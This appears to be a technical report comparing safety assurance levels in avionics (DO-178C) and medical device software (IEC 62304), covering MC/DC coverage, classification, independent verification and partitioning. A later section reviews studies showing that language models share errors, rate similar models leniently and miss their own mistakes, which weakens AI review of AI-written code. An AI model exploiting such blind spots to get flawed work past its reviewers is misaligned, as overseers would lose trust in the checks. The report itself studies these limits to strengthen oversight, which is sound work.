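The tests TTF, FTF and FTT give the faulty program full MC/DC. TTF and FTF show that the gear can change the outcome, and FTF and FTT show the same for the button. The code has no altitude condition, so nothing else needs covering. The program also passes all three tests, because the aircraft is low in each of them. A team could therefore report full coverage at the strictest level and no failed tests for a horn that would badly distract the crew.

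The test TFF exposes the mistake, but only the requirement gives the tester a reason to write it. If the horn should sound below 500 feet, someone has to check what it does above 500 feet. MC/DC would have required a test like this for the correct program, to show that the height affects the outcome. But this code omits the height, so measuring coverage doesn't reveal that anything is missing.

Structural coverage checks the tests, and it can reveal extra code but not missing code. This is why DO-178C counts only the coverage that requirements-based tests achieve, as Hayhurst and colleagues explain. If coverage is incomplete, the team may add tests, but must base them on requirements too. Testers who write tests by reading the code tend to accept whatever the code does as the expected result. A coding agent that writes a function and then derives tests from it has the same weakness, because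 any condition it omitted from the code is likely to be missing from the tests.

At level C and above, a reviewer must compare the source code with the low-level requirements, which gives the team another chance to catch the mistake. Level D doesn't require this review, so catching the mistake depends on testing the high-level requirement thoroughly.

Testing every combination, rather than stopping at MC/DC, becomes impractical as a decision gains inputs. The example has only eight combinations, but the number doubles with each additional input, while the minimum number of tests for MC/DC usually rises by one. A decision with 36 inputs would need at least 37 tests for MC/DC and about 69 billion for every combination. At 100 tests per second, testing every combination would take nearly 22 years. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of 20,256 logical expressions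 in level A software from five airborne systems in 1995. Of these, 16,491, or about 81%, had a single condition, and only two had 36 or more.

### What each level costs

The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost. Level A has 2.7 times as many as level D, but agreeing the plans with the regulator and achieving MC/DC for a flight control computer each count as one objective or a few, however much work they take. Cost data are scarce, and the figures that follow all concern level A. None gives the cost of moving between levels, so there is no sound basis for quoting a cost for level B, C or D. Under DO-178C, the only verification cost for level E software is justifying its classification.

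Umer gives self-reported staffing figures for one company that develops level A flight control software. It has five to ten developers and another 22 to 40 people, about four per developer, who work as systems engineers, builders of test and simulation environments, testers, configuration managers, quality assurance staff and certification specialists. These figures overstate the staffing that level A itself requires, because a company would need systems engineers and simulators for a flight control computer anyway. The testers, configuration managers, quality assurance staff and certification specialists number 12 to 20, or roughly two per developer, and some of them would still be necessary at level D.

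Umer also compared two projects at this company. One followed the traditional sequence of requirements, design, code and tests, and the other worked in short cycles, known as agile development. The agile project met the objectives of level A with 76% less effort per requirement, although the team had to repeat some verification work in every cycle. If this is right, the way a team works can change the effort needed for the same level by a factor of about four. The evidence is weak because there were only two projects and Umer was evaluating his own method. The agile team may also have been more experienced or had easier requirements.

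The most common complaint is about MC/DC. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a survey in which many aviation software developers called it difficult and its cost exorbitant. The survey measured opinions rather than money or hours spent, and people who have to pay for a requirement have a reason to dislike it. Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of information on how to do MC/DC.

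The 1995 count of 20,256 logical expressions allows a rough check. If a team tested each expression separately, decision coverage would need two tests per expression, or about 40,500 in total. MC/DC would need one more test than the number of conditions in each expression, or between 48,000 and 49,300 in total, which is about a fifth more. For the 81% of expressions with a single condition, the two measures require the same tests.

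The number of tests accounts for only part of the work. Testers must find inputs to the whole program that produce the right combination of conditions deep inside it, and analysts must show that each condition had its effect. If the team relies on a tool to measure coverage, it may also need to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted. Hayhurst and colleagues list poor planning and inefficient testing among the common problems with MC/DC, so some of the cost that developers complain about may be avoidable. The cost of approval at a given level also seems to vary. Holloway and Graydon mention anecdotal reports of this, and suspect that some assessors require more proof than others that a project's documents are complete and consistent.

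## What medical device software must show in classes A to C

Medical device manufacturers classify their own software using a rule in clause 4.3 of IEC 62304. The 2015 amendment gives more weight to safeguards outside the software, so the same program can now be in the strictest class in one device and the least strict in another.

### The rule for choosing a class

The 2015 rule from the IEC comes down to three questions, which the manufacturer answers for the worst case:

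1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation? If it cannot, it is class A.
2. If it can, is the risk still unacceptable after allowing for safeguards outside the software? If the risk is acceptable, the software is class A.
3. If the risk is unacceptable, how badly could someone be hurt? Software that could cause only a non-serious injury is class B. Software that could cause death or serious injury is class C.

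A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

An electric heating pad for back pain might have a small program that controls its temperature. If the program leaves the heater on, the pad could burn a patient badly enough to do permanent damage, so without other safeguards the program is class C. If the manufacturer adds a thermostat that works independently of the program and limits the worst outcome to a mild burn, but still considers that risk unacceptable, the same code is class B. With a stricter thermostat that cuts the power before the pad can burn anyone, the same code is class A.

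The manufacturer also decides what counts as an unacceptable risk. The IEC refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, which makes the company's management responsible for the criteria. Two makers of heating pads could therefore put equivalent programs in different classes and both be following the rule. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA publishes a probability target for each kind of failure condition.

According to the Johner Institute, if a manufacturer does not classify its software, all of it counts as class C. Forgetting to classify therefore leads to too much checking rather than too little. Companies that make ordinary software often have the opposite default.

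### Assuming that the software will fail

When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. The IEC sets the probability of a software failure at 1, so the estimate depends only on the probabilities of what happens afterwards. Suppose the heating pad's thermostat fails to cut the power once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and an overheating pad burns the patient half the time. The probability of a burn is then 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. A better thermostat would reduce this figure, but a better program would not, because the probability of a software failure stays at 1.

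This prevents a circular argument. The class determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must check the software, so a manufacturer that started by claiming its software rarely fails would be assuming the result of checks it had not yet done. The FAA avoids the same problem by leaving coding mistakes out of its probability calculations.

According to the Johner Institute, manufacturers tend to overlook that the assumption applies only to choosing the class. The institute also calls the definitions of classes B and C problematic, because they describe software whose risk is unacceptable and regulators generally do not allow products with unacceptable risks on the market. Read literally, the definitions would let manufacturers sell only class A software. They make more sense as a description of an imaginary device whose software always fails. The manufacturer then has to develop and check the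 real software well enough to make the real risk acceptable.

### Safeguards outside the software

A safeguard counts as external if it is outside the software system, even if it is inside the device. The Johner Institute's examples include a mechanism shaped so that it cannot trap a finger, a motor that physically cannot turn fast enough to cause harm, and a second, independent program on its own hardware that checks the first and steps in when something goes wrong. A person who checks the device's output before anyone acts on it can also count.

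Manufacturers must verify that each safeguard is in place and works. If the safeguard is a person, this usually means testing whether users notice a wrong value and respond correctly. Boeing's MCAS on the 737 MAX is a warning, because its hazard rating relied on pilots responding in a way that none of the three crews did.

A component that monitors another component of the same software system can reduce the risk, but it cannot lower the class. The manufacturer has to assume that the system fails, so it cannot rely on one part of that system to catch failures in the others.

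The 2006 rule was based mainly on severity. Software that could not injure anyone was class A, software that could cause a non-serious injury was class B, and software that could cause death or serious injury was class C. A hardware safeguard could lower the class by only one step. The 2015 rule is based on the remaining risk instead of severity alone, and it also lets independent software and healthcare procedures, such as a nurse double-checking a dose, lower the class.

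In Jama Software's webinar recap, *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, one of the experts drafting the next edition, says the IEC made the change to help manufacturers who consistently ended up in class C. He thinks it is debatable whether this worked.

Manufacturers may add external safeguards after the first classification and then classify the software again, so they can compare the price of a thermostat with the cost of class C development. This incentive seems useful, because a thermostat also protects patients from software faults that reviewers and testers miss. But the incentive tempts manufacturers to exaggerate how well a safeguard works, particularly if the safeguard is only an instruction to the user.

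### What each class requires

The IEC marks each requirement with the classes it applies to. The table summarises the main ones as they stand after the 2015 amendment.

| Activity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the development | Yes | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Write and check the software requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identify any separation between components that safety depends on | No | No | Yes |
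| Divide the software into units, its smallest parts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |
| Write the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verify each unit | No | Yes | Yes, against extra criteria |
| Put the units together and test the combination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the whole system against its requirements | Yes, since 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Look for defects typical of the chosen programming technology | No | Yes | Yes |
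| Record known defects and archive the release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse how the software could contribute to hazardous situations, and verify the safeguards | Only when the software changes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain the software, control its versions and resolve problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biggest step is from class A to class B, where the manufacturer starts to examine how the software works inside. The step from B to C mainly adds detailed design and stricter criteria for units, such as whether the code gives its variables a starting value before using them. The biggest step in DO-178C, from level D to level C, also comes where examination of the software's inner workings begins.

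Class A is now similar to level D. Before 2015, the IEC did not require manufacturers of class A software to test the whole system. Now they must verify every requirement, usually by testing, and record which test covers which requirement. For each test, they must keep the expected and actual results, the software version, the equipment and tools, the date and the tester's name. As at level D, nobody has to review the code.

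IEC 62304 leaves more to the manufacturer than DO-178C does. For class B and C software, manufacturers choose their own methods for verifying units, which may be tests or reviews. If they use tests, they must assess whether the test procedures are adequate. IEC 62304 does not require any particular measure of structural coverage for class C, whereas DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A.

The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to develop all their software professionally, which it believes leads automatically to compliance with class C. It regards the standard as the minimum for acceptable work, and thinks manufacturers who skip the detailed design for class B software are saving effort in the wrong place. It also warns that developers find it hard to follow different rules within one system, and that arguing about the class can take more time than a lower class would save.

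The institute sells training and advice on medical software, so it has some interest in manufacturers doing more. But its warning about time lost to arguing applies to any team that sorts its changes into review tiers. If the tiers differ by only half an hour of reviewing, a ten-minute discussion about which one applies takes up a third of the time saved. Tiers are more likely to save time if they differ a lot and the rule for choosing one is quick to apply.

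A manufacturer that lacks the required evidence for software already on the market can follow a separate route. It compares the documents it has with those the standard requires, estimates how much creating each missing one would reduce the risk, and creates those that are worth the effort. At a minimum, it must have records of system tests and document why continued use of the software is justified. Kaestner says in the Jama Software webinar that some manufacturers have used this route "to cheat", and the drafters of the next edition propose to turn it into non-binding guidance.

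### The Therac-25 with and without interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target placed between the beam and the patient. Without the target in place, the full beam could hit the patient. *IEC 62304 Ed. 2*, by Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz, reports that programming errors the manufacturer had not detected led to massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and that three patients died. The paper attributes the errors to weaknesses in how the manufacturer produced the software.

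The Therac-20, an earlier machine, ran similar software but also had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam if the machine is not set up correctly, regardless of what the software does. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software for much of this protection. One of the software errors occurred when an operator mistyped a treatment setting and corrected it within a few seconds. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same error in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but had not caused an overdose.

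The 2015 rule puts the two machines' software in different classes. The Therac-25's software could contribute to a hazardous situation, a full-strength beam with no target in place. No adequate safeguard outside the software prevented this, and the injury could be fatal, so the software is class C.

In the Therac-20, the manufacturer would still have to assume that the software fails, but the interlocks would also have to fail before the beam could harm anyone. If the manufacturer could show that the interlocks work and that the remaining risk is acceptable, the software would be class A. Otherwise it would stay in class C. Class B would not apply, because an overdose could still kill a patient even though the interlocks make one less likely.

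The class therefore applies to the software in a particular machine, and anyone who reuses the code elsewhere must classify it again. The Therac-20 also shows a weakness of giving credit for external safeguards. Its interlocks protected patients so well that a serious software error went unnoticed, and similar code then went into a machine without them. A manufacturer today could legitimately develop such software as class A, without documenting its architecture or verifying its units, and a later team might mistake its clean record for evidence that the code is good.

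Assuming that software will fail might have helped the Therac-25's manufacturer more than any particular test. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. Clause 4.3 of IEC 62304 would have required the manufacturer to assume a software failure and ask what else would protect the patient. *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, from the training company Medical Device HQ, rightly calls it uncertain whether following the standard would have prevented all of the machine's problems.

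### The FDA's documentation levels

Manufacturers that want to sell a device in the United States must also choose one of two documentation levels, which the FDA introduced in its 2023 guidance on premarket submissions to replace three older "levels of concern". The Enhanced level applies if a failure of the software could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise, the Basic level applies. Manufacturers judge this risk before allowing for safeguards such as interlocks.

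| Rule | Software without interlocks | Same software with effective interlocks |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, 2006 | Class C | Class B |
| IEC 62304, 2015 | Class C | Class A |
| FDA, 2023 | Enhanced | Enhanced |

The FDA's documentation levels determine which documents a manufacturer submits, while the classes in IEC 62304 determine which work it does. The Johner Institute notes that the FDA's separate guidance on validating software does not distinguish between documentation levels. SoftwareCPR, a consultancy, says the guidance lets rigor vary with risk but requires essentially every element of validation regardless. A manufacturer that omits work under class A in Europe may therefore have to do much of it anyway to sell the device in the United States.

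The FDA has a good reason to ignore safeguards at this stage. If it counted them when judging risk, manufacturers would submit the least evidence about the devices that depend most on safeguards to be safe. The Enhanced level lets reviewers see more of those devices' software design and testing. The drawback is that manufacturers can't get a lower level by adding safeguards that make a machine safer.

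### Two levels in the draft second edition

The drafters of the second edition propose two "process rigour levels", with level I replacing class A and level II replacing classes B and C. An earlier attempt at a second edition kept all three classes. Värri and colleagues, who described that attempt in 2019, wanted to preserve the rigor of class C and avoid major changes, which would force manufacturers to retrain staff and might make regulators less willing to accept the standard. Kaestner says the attempt stalled because the main stakeholders could not agree. It left behind a two- or three-page design specification, which calls for two levels and now guides the project.

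The drafters' main reason for merging classes B and C is to simplify classification. NSF adds that two levels are more consistent with IEC 81001-5-1, a health software security standard. *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), an article by the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, explains that the merger removes a grey area between serious and non-serious injuries. Manufacturers would no longer have to decide, for example, whether a burn from a heating pad could do permanent damage.

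The simplification may be smaller than it looks, because manufacturers will still have to argue about the line between the two levels. Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* says software can qualify for level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. The drafters are putting much of their effort into an annex that explains "worst case", "unlikely" and "negligible harm". The design specification, as IntuitionLabs describes it, is stricter, reserving level I for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation and putting any software that implements a safeguard in level II. The two versions could assign different levels to the same device's software, and the wording may still change.

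The drafters also want to relax the assumption that software fails. Manufacturers would assume that the software contains defects, but could argue that a defect is unlikely to cause a failure. Kaestner and Furlong write the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a defect shows up as a failure. A manufacturer that cannot quantify P1 should assume the highest level. The change is more realistic, because a defect that appears only on 29 February causes few failures. But it weakens the protection against circular arguments, since the manufacturer would judge how its own software fails before deciding how carefully to check it. The Therac-25's typing error also needed an unusual sequence of events, and a manufacturer might well have called it unlikely.

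Kaestner and Furlong expect a change to two levels to raise the requirements at both. All manufacturers would have to plan the software's architecture and document how they verify it and how independent that verification is. Those at level II would also need a static code review, which examines the code without running it. If level II took over all the requirements of class C, manufacturers of class B software would have to add detailed design.

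The design specification does let manufacturers vary how they carry out each activity, and it says that rigor should match the product's intended use and risk. The Johner Institute quotes its example of design reviews, which range from pair programming, where two developers work on the same code together, to formal reviews. A team could apply this idea without many tiers by requiring a second person's involvement in all consequential changes, then deciding how formal that involvement needs to be.

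The published timetables for the second edition of IEC 62304 conflict. *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, by the engineering company Critical Software, puts the start of the final draft stage at 22 May 2026 and expects publication in late 2026 or after. Another page by the company gives 12 August 2026 as the publication date. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group was about to issue a second committee draft, an earlier stage at which national committees still comment on the text. The institute does not expect the final draft until 2028, and the IEC forecasts publication in October 2028.

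The later dates are much more likely. ISS's *Health software*, a project record from the Serbian standards institute, shows the revision at the committee draft stage. IntuitionLabs still described it as a draft in an October 2026 update, after Critical Software's August date had passed. It is unclear whether the second committee draft came out in August, as a German electrotechnical association had expected. Manufacturers can declare conformity only to a published edition, so they will probably use classes A to C for at least two more years.

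## Independent verification

Suppose a landing gear horn must sound when the gear is up below 500 feet, and the programmer takes this as height above sea level instead of height above the ground. The horn works at a coastal airport. In Denver, where the runways are more than 5,000 feet above sea level, it stays silent while the aircraft lands with its gear up. If the same programmer writes the tests, the tests will probably repeat the misreading and the program will pass. More tests by that programmer would not help much. For software whose failure would be most dangerous, DO-178C therefore requires someone other than the developer to do some of the checking.

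### What DO-178C means by independence

Under DO-178C, verification of a requirement, design, piece of code or set of tests is independent when someone other than its developer does it. Two programmers can therefore independently verify each other's work. The purpose of independence is explained in DO-248C, the official supporting document. According to *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, independence prevents a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification.

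Where independence applies to testing, the person who writes code from the low-level requirements should not also write the tests from them. LDRA reports that the same person may write tests from the high-level requirements, because teams usually develop those more collaboratively. The horn's programmer could therefore write some of the tests even at level A. However, a second person would have to check the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, and should ask during that check what "500 feet" refers to.

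A tool may replace the human verifier if it does an equivalent job. For example, a program that finds every variable used before it has a value does not depend on the programmer's assumptions about the code. If nobody checks the tool's output, the team must first qualify the tool. Independence also matters in qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an unofficial paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, concludes that for the two strictest categories of tool, a tool's developers should not write the cases for checking it in use.

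Quality assurance needs a different kind of independence, because its staff must have enough authority to get problems fixed. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* gives the example of making engineers act on problem reports. A junior colleague without that authority can still verify code independently.

DO-178C does not require independent verifiers to work for another company or report to another manager. Two programmers who sit next to each other and share a deadline can verify each other's code, even though both may be tempted to approve it quickly, because the definition of independence only covers who did the work.

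### How many objectives need independence

Published counts of the objectives that need independence differ. Rapita Systems gives 33 at level A, 21 at level B, 8 at level C and 5 at level D. *What is DO-178C?*, a page by the engineering software company Ansys, gives 30, 18, 5 and 2, which is three fewer at each level.

The three objectives for dealing with the regulator are the likely cause of the difference between the two sets of figures, because they are the same at all four levels. Holloway and Graydon list 13 verification objectives that need independence at level B, and adding the five for quality assurance gives Ansys's 18. LDRA also omits the regulator objectives from its list of areas that need independence. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, if the FAA chooses not to be involved, an applicant can treat those three as satisfied once it has produced the required data, which would be odd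 if they needed an independent check. Rapita Systems does not explain its figures, but the lower set fits the other evidence better.

| Level | Verification objectives | Verification objectives needing independence | Quality assurance objectives needing independence | Total needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 41 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| C | 34 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

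At level B, someone other than the developer must check that the high-level and low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and compliant with the requirements above them. They must also check that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code and finished program comply with the low-level requirements. The two objectives for configuration data and three measures of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code also require independence. Level A requires it for 12 more objectives, including checks on the architecture and on whether the test procedures and results are correct.

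DO-178C requires independence for 13 verification objectives at level B and none at level C, a drop that is easy to miss in the totals because they also count quality assurance objectives. Someone must review level C code, but the reviewer can be its author, who may also write and run the tests. At levels C and D, only quality assurance must be independent, and its auditors might never read the code.

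Ordinary software companies that require a colleague to approve every change are therefore stricter than level C about independent review, though usually much less strict about everything else. Avionics experts evidently thought that planned, documented checking by the author was enough for major failure conditions, and reserved the expense of a second person for worse ones.

### Independence in medical device software

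IEC 62304 lets manufacturers decide who does each task, whatever the software's safety class. The developer of class C software may therefore also verify it under this standard. Any rules on independence have to come from elsewhere.

For electrical medical equipment that contains programmable systems, the general safety standard IEC 60601-1 requires the person with overall responsibility for validation to be independent of the design team. It also bars designers from being responsible for validating their own design. These rules cover only validation, so they do not guarantee that a second person reads the code.

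In its nonbinding guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA calls self-validation extremely difficult and prefers an independent evaluation where possible, especially for higher-risk uses. A company can hire outsiders or assign employees who know enough to judge the project but did not work on that design. The FDA acknowledges that small firms may have to be creative about this.

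Until 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality system regulation required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the design stage under review. The regulation that replaced it takes most of its content from ISO 13485:2016, the international standard on quality management for medical devices. ISO 13485 requires design reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but it does not explicitly require anyone without direct responsibility for the stage.

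The new regulation still requires some independence. Management must give the necessary independence to people who manage, perform and verify work affecting quality, and auditors may not audit their own work. Many manufacturers will probably keep the outside reviewer, because their procedures already include one and the 2002 guidance still recommends it. But a company that drops the role can now justify that more easily than it could in 2025.

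Documenting independence, as proposed for the second edition of IEC 62304, would at least show when authors check their own work, even if the standard still allows it.

### Person, department or organisation

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants. It sets how independent assessors must be from developers, using four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. The minimum independence for assessing whether a system is safe enough is as follows.

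| Safety integrity level | Who must do the assessment |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department in harder cases |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation in harder cases |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

Cases are harder when the company has little experience with similar designs, or when the design is unusually complex or new. DO-178C's independent verifier corresponds to the table's first row, even at level A. The comparison is imperfect because the table covers a judgement about safety as a whole, while DO-178C's rule covers individual checks. In aviation, the regulator, which is outside the company, also reviews the evidence.

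Verification by a separate department helps protect against pressure from a shared manager, but not necessarily against a shared misunderstanding. If the horn's requirement is ambiguous, an engineer in another company may misread it the same way as the developer, particularly if both learned from the same textbooks.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Some designers have separate teams write versions of the same program, then run them side by side and compare the results, hoping that independently written versions will not fail together. DO-178C has a section on the independence of such versions. The FAA points to a note in it that the section is not intended to justify a lower software level.

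*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simple missile defence system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

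Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students worked separately, so copying is an unlikely explanation for the shared failures. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Having separate authors still helped, since in about four out of five failures no other program failed on that input, although the worst program alone accounted for half of all failures.

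The experiment is limited as evidence about review because the students wrote programs instead of checking them, and there was only one specification. A reviewer may find it easier to recognise a mistake than to avoid making one. But a reviewer has to understand the same difficult parts of the specification as the author, so it is risky to assume that the two will miss different things.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

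Language models, the AI systems behind coding agents, learn from overlapping collections of text and code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

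Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewing model from another company may therefore help less than a team expects.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), measures how similar models are while adjusting for accuracy, because two very accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes differ. After this adjustment, models' mistakes still became more similar as the models became more capable. Models also gave higher scores to similar models when judging their answers. An AI reviewer with this bias would be most lenient towards code from models like itself, whose mistakes it is also more likely to share.

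Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, and the figures do not come from code review. The 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a team needs to know how often the reviewer misses the author's mistakes.

### Models that check their own work

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 models by planting identical errors either in a model's own earlier output or in a user's message. The models often corrected an error in the user's message but left the same error in their own text. The average "blind spot", roughly the share of errors they could correct for someone else but not for themselves, was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

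The models could evidently have corrected many of these errors but did not. A fresh session that is given the code as someone else's work might remove much of this weakness. It would not help if the model misunderstands a requirement every time it reads it, as the horn's programmer might. Tsui's models also did not reason at length before answering, whereas many coding agents now do.

Models write worse tests when they work from faulty code, which is when a team most needs good tests. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared tests that 11 models wrote from correct and incorrect code. Tests written from correct code were 57% more accurate and detected 24% more bugs. On code from real projects, tests written from incorrect code were 47% worse at detecting bugs. Adding a plain-language description of what the code should do improved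 bug detection by 34%, which supports DO-178C's rule that tests be based on requirements.

However, a related model can be a useful reviewer, especially after training for the job. OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT, which is built on the same family of models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that the model caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticisms to the human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported some bugs that did not exist, though people working with it did so less often than the model alone. The contractors did not know the software or its users as a colleague would, so the result doesn't show that the model could replace a colleague.

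### One model writes the code and the tests

A coding agent usually writes both the code and the tests from the low-level requirements. If the agent counts as the developer, this fails DO-178C's definition of independence wherever independence is required, because the code and tests have the same author. At levels C and D it would break no rule on independence, since no verification objective requires it.

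When the same model writes both the code and its tests, the tests add little independence at any assurance level because they tend to repeat the code's mistakes. Writing the tests in a second session gives them a nominally different author, but the same model will probably misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. Running the tests is still useful because a computer executes them regardless of what the model believed, and they can expose slips such as a reversed comparison.

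Avionics engineers had a similar problem before coding agents. Some teams write a formal design model of the software, generate code from it and then verify the code against the same model. LDRA warns that the code can match the model while both are wrong about the real world, for example because a positive value should be negative. It recommends additional verification against the requirements. A team with a coding agent could similarly have a person write the most important tests from the requirement before the agent starts.

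### A second model reviews the code

DO-178C's definition of independence refers to people and tools. A reviewing model is not a person, so the team would have to argue that it is a tool whose work is equivalent to a human review. Choosing a model from a particular supplier would not be enough to show this.

There is little evidence that review by a model is equivalent to review by a person. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as reviewers of assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or meets some other requirement. Most of the models reviewed relatively well, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and the paper concluded that people were still needed. Stronger models are now available, and assurance cases are not code, so the study doesn't settle how well current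 models review code. It is still a reason to test a model before relying on its reviews.

A second model can provide some independence, depending on how many of the first model's mistakes it shares. Suppose a review catches 70 of every 100 bugs and leaves 30. If a second reviewer has the same catch rate and its misses are independent of the first's, it will catch 21 of those 30 and leave nine. If it has exactly the same weaknesses, all 30 remain, although the change now has two approvals. Most pairs will fall between these two cases.

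A team can measure how well a reviewing model catches an agent's mistakes by collecting bugs that earlier agents wrote, including some that reached users, and counting how many the model finds. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows why the team should test the author and reviewer together instead of multiplying their separate success rates. The team should also give the reviewer the original requirement and withhold the author's explanation at first. For example, an explanation that a warning horn compares the altimeter reading with 500 feet could lead the reviewer to misread the requirement in the same way. Meta uses an automated reviewer for some changes, and the review decision also depends on an estimate of each change's risk.

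### A person approves a summary written by the model

A reviewer who approves a change after reading only a summary has not independently verified it under DO-178C if the item to be verified is the code. The standard requires someone other than the developer to verify the item itself. This arrangement looks the most like independent verification on paper because someone other than the developer has signed off the change, but that person has verified only the summary.

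A model's summary of its own code does not provide independent verification, because it can repeat the model's misunderstanding. For example, "The horn sounds when the gear is up below 500 feet" would accurately describe the requirement and plausibly describe faulty code, so the reader would have nothing to object to. A clear, confident summary may also discourage the reader from opening the code.

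Yu and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe how reviewers who have to dig a safety argument out of hundreds of pages may end up commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning. A short summary saves them that work but leaves out the evidence they would need to dispute the argument.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes that the written rules for an AI system should name evidence that the human reviewer can get without using the system, and should require the reviewer to use that evidence. He considers an instruction to "review outputs before accepting them" inadequate because it does not specify what to check or what to do if the check fails. He is promoting his own framework and does not test whether it catches more mistakes, but the proposal fits the purpose of independence well.

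The approver could read the horn requirement before the summary and write down what should happen in a few situations, including an aircraft 300 feet above a runway in Denver with its gear up. The team would then run those cases on the program. This takes a few minutes, and the approver doesn't have to read any code. It would expose the mistake because the expected results come from someone who has not seen the model's interpretation.

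## Separating components so that some can be classed lower

Strict checking costs less if only part of a system needs it. A cockpit computer might run the autopilot alongside a program that counts how often the crew uses the cabin lights. If the counter cannot disturb the autopilot, safety does not require checking the counter as strictly. Aviation and medicine accept this argument, but the developer has to prove that the components are separate.

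### The strictest rating spreads by default

Software that shares a computer with more critical software takes the higher level unless something stops its faults from spreading. Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the FAA, that a level D program that overwrites the autopilot's memory can do as much harm as a faulty autopilot, but has had only level D checking. Under IEC 62304, the parts of a medical device program similarly inherit its class by default.

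Older aircraft mostly gave each function its own computer, and faults stayed where they arose because the computers shared so little. But a large airliner could need as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and each added cost, weight and heat. Newer designs run several functions on one shared system, called integrated modular avionics, and use partitioning to isolate the programs from one another.

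The default also discourages manufacturers from adding useful functions. Without partitioning, a self-test or an advisory message inside an autopilot would have to meet level A, so a manufacturer might leave it out. Partitioning can therefore make an aircraft safer as well as cheaper.

Rushby advises separating two level A programs from each other, even though both have had the strictest checking. A fault in one program can damage another without affecting the first, so tests of the first may not reveal it. It is also much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job.

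Rushby's benchmark for partitioning is a system in which every program has its own computer and dedicated lines to the others. A more practical requirement is that nothing in one partition may affect how software in another behaves or performs, except through the messages they are meant to exchange. Developers can then test a program while the other partitions are empty and expect it to behave the same once they are full.

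### How faults spread and how partitioning blocks them

A faulty program can write into another program's data. To prevent this, the kernel, the core of the operating system, assigns each partition its own area of memory, and a hardware unit checks every access. When the kernel switches between partitions, it also saves and restores the processor's working values, so that each program resumes with its own. Another method adds the memory checks to the program itself. Rushby cites a case where this slowed the program by only 4%, but it requires developers to analyse every program, whereas they need to prove the hardware method only once.

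**Processor time.** A program stuck in a loop could use all the processor time. ARINC 653, a standard interface between avionics programs and the operating system, handles this with time partitions, which are fixed slots in a repeating schedule. Suppose the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds and gives the autopilot 40, the displays 40 and the light counter 20. If the counter gets stuck, a timer returns control to the kernel after 20 milliseconds, and the autopilot starts on time.

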